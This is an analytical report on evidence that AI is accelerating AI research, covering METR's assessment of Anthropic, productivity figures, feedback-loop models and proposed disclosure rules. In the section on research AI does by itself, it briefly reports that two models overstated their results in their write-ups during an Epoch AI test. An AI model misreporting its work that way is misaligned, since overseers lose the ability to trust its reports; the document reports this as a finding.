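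*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But a company that can keep adding chips may avoid a shortage of computing power for experiments that could slow a company with a fixed supply. METR's finding is therefore better evidence about what Anthropic can do in 2027 than about whether software could improve explosively without more chips.

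### What Anthropic removed

Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, the analysis of bottlenecks and METR's reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

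The removed evidence might not settle the matter even if Anthropic published it. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to interpret it.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it depends on AI companies for access and acknowledges that criticising their redactions could affect what they show it in future. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also had commercial interests at stake. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported that the company invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. None of this shows that the estimate is wrong, but readers have to take much of the estimate on trust.

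### What the companies' own figures measure

Companies have published more striking numbers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Staff have also estimated how much AI helps them, most recently by voting with emoji in informal polls.

| Measure at Anthropic | Reported change |
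|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | 8 times as much |
| Researchers' output with AI, by their own estimate, March 2026 | 4 times as much |
| Staff members' speed with AI, by their own estimate, October 2026 | 12 times as fast |
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast |

The numbers differ because only the last measures how fast the models improve. A share of code or tasks measures how much of the work AI does. If writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, even instantaneous coding would make the project only 1.4 times faster, or less if people spend some of the saved time checking the code.

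Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaEvolve found a way to speed up an important calculation in the training of Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%.

Anthropic says that its eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR still concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). Others at METR disagree. If output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, for example, eight times as much code doubles output, and the gain is smaller if each line is less valuable than before.

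AI also does work that people would have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. But Anthropic would probably not have had an engineer spend four years on those errors, so the fixes didn't save it that much time.

### How far to trust staff estimates

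The fourfold figure is the median answer from a poll in which Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams about projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, for a fourfold speed-up of labour, AI would have to be as useful as making every employee do everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking, which it calls very unlikely.

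People have misjudged the effect of AI on their own work before. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% *longer* to complete tasks with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Users of AI tools whom METR (2026) later surveyed estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time of the trial, and 2 times as valuable in March 2026. The two groups were different, so the comparison is loose, but it gives a reason to discount people's own estimates.

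METR believes that developers had become faster with AI by early 2026, but METR (2026) calls its newer data very weak evidence of how much faster, partly because it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who took part. Task times were also hard to record when developers ran several AI agents at once. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) gave little weight to the company's staff survey because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

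OpenAI has released data on pretraining that don't depend on anyone's opinion. METR noted on 24 November 2026 that they show log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, falling several times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. This suggests that progress has accelerated at a second company, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed, since more computing power or better data would also reduce log-perplexity.

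### Research that AI does by itself

AI already outperforms people at parts of AI research in some controlled tests. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to make the code for training a small AI system run as fast as possible. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

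That test fixes the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic has also tried a more open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's potential. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing power. The agents designed all the experiments themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

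A third study, by Anthropic, tested judgement by taking 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn and asking various models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestions from the best model of November 2025 better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and those from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. Because Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, this shows that the models are improving but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

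AI has done worse in tests by outsiders. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human-designed one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method.

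*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) had found a similar weakness. Kirgis and co-authors gave agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who did the original work rejected both results.

These failures don't contradict METR's estimate, because an AI with few good ideas of its own can still help a researcher test theirs much faster. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs of this. The tests are evidence against the idea that companies could already keep the same pace without people, but they cover only three research problems, and newer models have come out since.

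### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI makes research much faster, public records of discoveries should show it. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for a speedup in such records for computer security, mathematics and algorithms.

The change was largest in security. Developers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, disclosed 9 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 36 in less than half of 2026. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August. Serious vulnerabilities rose less than minor ones. METR thought progress in mathematics had probably accelerated, but found this hard to measure. In 2026 AI helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, one of them by finding a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration.

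METR found no clear acceleration in algorithms, the area closest to AI research. It examined seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish on fixed hardware, which kept rising by about 50 Elo points a year. Another was the fastest time to train a small language model in a public contest. AI had contributed five improvements in that contest, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the total progress. New records in the contest had come more regularly since September 2025, and METR could not rule out that some contestants had used AI without mentioning it.

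METR found this puzzling because AI systems had set records on individual optimisation problems at little cost. One explanation is that people have spent far more using AI to find vulnerabilities than using it to improve public algorithms. Another is that AI companies keep their best algorithms secret. A doubling at Anthropic could therefore be real without appearing in any public record, but the public data don't independently support it.

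### From a doubled pace to superintelligence

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks a doubled pace implies a far larger speed-up of the researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses three steps to estimate this speed-up at about tenfold.

Cotra first separates software from hardware. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and its training compute, and growth in training compute did not speed up, so algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. They have to improve three times as fast if they used to provide half the progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they provided two-thirds. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI, she uses a range of 2 to 3.

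Next, she assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. If computing power stays fixed, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers have to work 4 to 9 times as fast to make progress 2 to 3 times as fast.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain the doubled pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI would need to speed up researchers by perhaps 10 times, as if everyone at Anthropic doing research experienced ten days for each day that passes outside. She says that much more or less is plausible.

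She notes that this fits the 12-fold figure from Anthropic's staff polls, but METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. Her second step also depends on how much computing power went to experiments. If Anthropic increased it as much as AI increased labour, as Tadepalli suggests, both would need to rise only 2- to 3-fold. So a doubled pace alone doesn't show that researchers are ten times faster.

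Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers more and more. She writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Other forecasters have also moved their predicted dates earlier. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

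The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November 2026. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Previously, the author who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The update gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Its main evidence is the estimate that AI already speeds up research at one company, so its forecasts and Cotra's extrapolation do not independently confirm each other.

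### Whether the acceleration compounds

The dates depend heavily on how much progress it takes to double the pace again. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, and that the pace doubles with every further year's worth of progress at the old rate. The first doubling takes six months, the second three months and the third six weeks, so the pace becomes infinite within a year. If each doubling instead takes four years' worth, that takes four years.

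If each doubling of the pace requires twice as much progress as the one before, starting from one year's worth, every doubling takes six months. The pace keeps rising but never becomes infinite. If AI's help stops growing fast enough to offset the loss of easy ideas, the pace falls even though the models keep improving.

A doubled pace could also come from a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, if outside inputs keep growing, a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself eventually doubles the speed of software progress. A loop with two-thirds of that strength triples it, which matches the top of Cotra's range. The real loop might be stronger than these figures suggest, because they describe the speed after the feedback has had its full effect, and Anthropic's speed-up has lasted only about a year.

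We can't tell from METR's figure of 1.9 which of these cases is closest to the truth. It compares the average rate over one year with the average over the previous nineteen months, so it doesn't show whether the pace was still rising in October 2026 or had leveled off at a higher rate.

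## What evidence would show a self-sustaining acceleration

The pace of AI progress can double for different reasons. Imagine three laboratories that used to double the efficiency of their software once a year and now double it twice a year. The first is buying computing power for experiments faster than before, and AI contributes nothing to its research. The second gave its researchers an AI assistant that made them much more productive, but newer assistants haven't helped them any further. At the third, AI does all the research, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one come sooner.

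Only the third laboratory is in a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if outside inputs stopped growing. The table gives each laboratory's pace, in doublings of efficiency per year, under four conditions. The figures come from Jones's equation with λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, so the returns to research, r, are 1.5 at all three. Outside inputs double every nine months at the first laboratory and every 18 months at the others. Without AI, the second and third would go back to one doubling a year.

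| Laboratory | Now | In a year, if outside inputs keep growing | In a year, if outside inputs stop growing | Just after switching off its AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought more computing power | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Gained one step up from AI | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 2 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1 |

### Telling the laboratories apart

All three laboratories are progressing at the same pace today. If outside inputs stop growing, the third still speeds up, while the other two slow down in exactly the same way. Switching off the AI distinguishes only the first laboratory from the other two, so identifying all three takes both tests.

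No leading company is likely to freeze its spending or switch off its AI for an experiment. Researchers can instead estimate how much progress the outside inputs would have produced alone and subtract that from the observed progress. With r at 1.5, outside inputs account for both of the first laboratory's yearly doublings. At the other two laboratories, they account for one doubling and leave one unexplained. A year later, the unexplained part has shrunk to about half a doubling at the second laboratory and grown to almost four doublings at the third. The trend in the unexplained part over several generations of models is therefore more informative than its size today.

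The subtraction is reliable only if the estimate of r is accurate. If researchers wrongly used an r of 1, they would be unable to explain two-thirds of a doubling at the first laboratory and might attribute it to AI, even though AI had contributed nothing.

We can't identify the third laboratory by its high yield from research either, since the yield, r, is 1.5 at all three. But if r fell below 1 at the third laboratory, progress there would begin to slow unless outside inputs made up the difference.

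A company could test how much AI speeds up its research by giving some teams the newest model and others an older one. Cunningham and colleagues ask for a randomised trial like this. They estimate that the feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) makes research about 15% more productive, whereas the recent figure is at most about 9%. If the two models were four points apart, the trial would have to distinguish a 1.75-fold gain in research output from a 1.4-fold gain. It would also have to measure finished research rather than lines of code.

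Generation times help show how far an acceleration could go, because growth can't be singular unless these times keep shrinking towards zero. Toby Ord has called on AI companies to report them. Public release dates are a poor substitute because staff often use a model for research before the public can.

The tests can show only whether the feedback is strong enough, at the time of testing, to sustain an acceleration. Even perfect data would not show that growth is singular, because that depends on the whole future curve.

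### Burtsev's reproduction number

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, Mikhail Burtsev combines the strength of the feedback and the rising difficulty of research in a single number:

reproduction number = (effect of better AI on research × share of the effect that gets through) / added difficulty

Suppose that making AI systems 1% better at research could make further research 0.8% more productive. The laboratory loses a quarter of that gain because people can't check the AI's work fast enough or some ideas fail in full-scale training, which leaves 0.6%. But the improvement has also used up some easy ideas, which makes further research 0.5% less productive. The reproduction number is 0.6/0.5, or 1.2.

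As with an infectious disease, the threshold is a reproduction number of 1. A small extra improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if the number is above 1, and its effect dies away if the number is below 1. Cunningham and colleagues derived a condition with the same threshold, and their rough figures give the loop a value of slightly under 0.6. If AI does all the research in Jones's equation, and greater efficiency adds research labour in proportion, the reproduction number is r.

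Burtsev warns that self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, because it is extremely slow when the reproduction number is just above the threshold of 1. Suppose research gets twice as hard every year and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research. According to the model's equations, a small extra gain would then take about 14 years to double if the reproduction number is 1.1, and about 1.6 years if it is 2.

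Rapid progress can also be mistaken for self-amplification. More money and computing power speed up research, but they also use up the easy ideas faster, so in the basic model the reproduction number stays the same. This is the first laboratory's situation. Feedback can also matter a great deal while the number is below 1. In one of Burtsev's illustrative scenarios, the number never reaches 1, but feedback still makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier.

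The number can change over time, so it matters when it is measured. In another scenario, it rises slightly above 1 and falls back well before artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, yet AGI still comes after 13 years instead of 24. Someone who measured the loop only at the end would find it too weak to sustain itself and might miss the earlier period when it was strong enough.

Measuring only one laboratory can also miss a self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose each improvement at either of two laboratories leads, on average, to 0.7 further improvements at the same laboratory and 0.4 at the other, through published papers or shared tools. Neither laboratory could sustain an acceleration alone, but together they could, because their combined reproduction number is 1.1.

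Nobody can yet calculate how much an improvement in AI's research ability speeds up later AI development. Benchmarks test whether AI can do research tasks, but Burtsev points out that they don't measure this effect. He recommends looking for signs that each gain in research ability is becoming more effective at producing the next.

### What researchers want companies to publish

AI companies hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues listed figures that they think companies could feasibly share. They think the biggest unknowns are how fast software efficiency is growing, how research spending is divided and how much AI contributes directly.

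| What companies could publish | What it would help to estimate | What outsiders have now |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | Growth of software efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year |
| Spending on staff, experiments and running AI researchers | Growth of research effort | Rough figures for staff and experiments, very little on AI researchers |
| Efficiency gains measured at several sizes of model | Whether software could keep improving without larger training runs | A few outside studies |
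| Trials of newer models against older ones | How much a more capable model adds to research | Mostly staff estimates |
| Share of technical advances produced by AI | AI's direct contribution | Scattered examples |

It would be harder to find out whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would hold research back. Ideally, a company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option Cunningham and colleagues suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Answers of 1.4, 1.4 and 2 times as much would suggest that either resource could partly make up for a shortage of the other, while answers of 1.1, 1.1 and 2 would suggest that neither would help much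 alone. These would still be opinions, with the same weaknesses as staff estimates of productivity.

Tadepalli's simulations suggest that the first figure to publish is how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations, and knowing only the rate of efficiency growth would resolve 45% of the uncertainty about whether one occurs. Knowing all the other inputs would resolve 24%, and the remaining 31% depends on how efficiency growth combines with them. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth produce an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

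This ranking applies only within his model, which leaves out computing power for experiments and training. If experiments are the bottleneck, even an exact figure for past efficiency growth could fail to settle the main question. But the figure would be useful in almost any model, since estimates of r also depend on it.

Companies have a reason to keep such data private. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's assessment because it could help competitors. Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures to officials and independent auditors, which wouldn't necessarily make the data public. They argue that current reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI that companies use for their own research or don't specify what to measure.

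Chan and colleagues list three purposes for these reports. To judge how likely an explosion is, governments would need estimates of the returns to research and of possible bottlenecks, including how each company divides its spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. To detect an explosion as it begins, they would need to track how much of the research AI does and how fast software is improving. To understand the risk of losing control over AI, they would need to know how companies oversee their AI research systems and what incidents those systems have been involved in.

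To tell whether an acceleration is self-sustaining, a regulator would need to know the pace of progress and the growth of outside inputs, as well as the share of research that AI does. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The second and third imaginary laboratories could both report the same rise, so that figure alone would not distinguish them.

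Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could place independent auditors inside some companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with inspectors at nuclear plants. Auditors who stayed for years could follow several generations of models, whereas METR had eleven weeks at Anthropic. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's quicker suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what it knows.

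### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has set a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a new version of the threshold among the recent changes to the policy. As Cotra describes it, the threshold has two parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects progress in overall capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
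- The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

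The disagreement in August was partly about wording. Anthropic had said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while its private estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. According to Brinsa, the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic later wrote in its share sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment.

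METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but this doesn't quite settle whether the first part of the policy's test has been met. METR compared the recent rate with a 19-month average that included a slow stretch, while the policy specifies the *fastest* sustained rate. If that rate was 20% above the average, the ratio would be about 1.6. The second part requires only that AI was "plausibly" the cause, so Anthropic could meet it without being sure. That makes sense for an early warning, because waiting for certainty could leave too little time to act.

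Meeting the threshold would show that AI had probably become important to the company's progress, but not that the progress could sustain itself. The first imaginary laboratory would fail the second part of the threshold, since its extra speed comes from computing power. The second and third laboratories would meet the threshold, although the second is about to slow down. A feedback loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself could also meet it, as long as outside inputs kept growing.

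Falling short of the threshold would not rule out self-sustaining acceleration either. If the third laboratory had begun at 1.2 doublings a year with constant outside inputs, it would have taken almost two years to reach 2, even though its progress would have been sustaining itself the whole time.

### What would count against an explosion

A commenter asked Thorstad what evidence short of an explosion would convince him that one was coming. People who expect an explosion should likewise be able to name results that would change their minds.

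One such result would be a gradual return towards the old pace while AI models kept improving and outside inputs kept growing as before. This would suggest that AI had given research a one-time boost, as at the second laboratory. Observers would need data from several generations of models, because a failed training run could explain one disappointing model.

A harder test would come when AI does all the research at some company. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would then become ten times faster within about a year and a half, if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9, the range of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and no other bottleneck appeared. If progress had not sped up after that time, either r would have to be below that range or another bottleneck would be slowing research.

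This test may be possible fairly soon. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark's May 2026 prediction of a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor autonomously. If that happened and progress didn't speed up, it would be much stronger evidence against an explosion than a missed date for full automation, which might only mean the forecast was too early.

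Better measurements could weaken the case sooner. A reliable finding that software efficiency was growing at the low end of current estimates would be strong evidence against an explosion driven by software alone. So would a series of trials in which each additional ECI point kept adding much less than 15% to research productivity, even as AI took over more of the work. A low figure from a single trial would be weaker evidence, because AI's effect on research seems to have been growing.

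If developing and testing a new system still took three months after AI had taken over the research, that would be evidence against capability growing without limit in a finite time, but not against a very large gain within a few years.

A slowdown after an acceleration would be harder to interpret. AI might have used up one kind of improvement, such as faster code. Burtsev points out that a new architecture or training method could allow more progress and start another period of self-amplification. Researchers would therefore have to find out whether the feedback had weakened in general or only for the methods in use at the time.
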